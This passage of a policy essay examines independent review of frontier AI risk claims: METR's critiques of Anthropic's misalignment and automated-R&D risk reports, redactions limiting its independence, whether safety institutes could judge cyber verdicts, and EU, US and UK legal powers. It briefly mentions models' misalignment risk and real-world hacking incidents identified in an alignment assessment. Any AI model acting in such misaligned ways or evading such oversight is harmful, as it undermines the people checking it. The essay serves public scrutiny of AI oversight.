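In their disclaimers, the institutes decline to judge developers' conclusions, but METR, the nonprofit that tested o1 in 2024, has judged one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

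They were much more critical of the supporting case, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Both parties rated the risk low, but the reason for that rating matters for later models. If the risk is low because a model can't do much, the conclusion no longer applies when a more capable model arrives, whereas an argument based on strong safeguards might still hold.

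METR has reached similarly mixed conclusions about automated research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim of very low risk in its February 2026 report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

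METR's independence had limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and ran no tests for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers said they had changed none of their conclusions. A thorough check would need both separate evidence and a separate judgment. The institutes gather their own evidence but don't reach a judgment, and METR formed its judgment using the developer's evidence.

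Anthropic has since moved closer to that by giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. The new terms give it no veto over their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

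In the first results from this arrangement, deeper access made METR better informed but left readers more dependent on its word. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

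Even preparing for an outside review can turn up problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth real-world hacking incident while gathering material for METR, after its own earlier search had missed them.

### Whether an institute could do this for cyber

UK AISI probably has the expertise to review a developer's cyber verdict, and it could do so without saying whether the model was safe to release. After testing Mythos 5, for example, it could have said that its results were consistent with Anthropic's Tier 1 but could not rule out Tier 2. Readers would then have known how well the results supported the verdict, and the institute would not have needed any more information to say so.

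An institute can review a developer's argument only after the developer has written it down. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's August Risk Report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's reviews of that report therefore do not cover cyber misuse, and an institute would have to work from the shorter reasoning in the system cards. OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical would be easier to use, although an institute would still have to interpret them.

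Institutes could also state whether developers had redacted anything important to a report's conclusions, as METR does at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They could add how long testers had the model and whether the developer had asked for changes. These disclosures would reveal no technical secrets and would make the selection effect much easier to judge.

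An institute might have good reasons to refuse. A favorable review could look like government approval, and a developer could cite it after an attack. If the review were unfavorable, the developer could end the institute's access, unless the law guaranteed that access.

### What legal powers would change

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the company has provided insufficient information. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

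These powers weaken the selection effect in who gets access, because a developer cannot simply turn away an evaluator it expects to be critical. They have less effect on what gets published, since the Act also requires the Commission to protect confidential information. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a compulsory evaluation would often come too late to inform the developer's first verdict. The institutes' voluntary arrangements remain better suited to informing that verdict.

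Testing is still voluntary under US policy. The June executive order states that its testing provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. One bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and authorize up to $20 million for it, according to Transformer. That would make the center harder to sideline but would change little about its work.

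A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and have CAISI license and oversee private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This would make outside review routine, though developers might choose lenient auditors. Anthropic's own draft leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act. Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic's draft was clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would override.

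UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed an international "Manchester Compact" that would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill. Until Parliament passes one, UK AISI will need a developer's permission to test a closed model before release.
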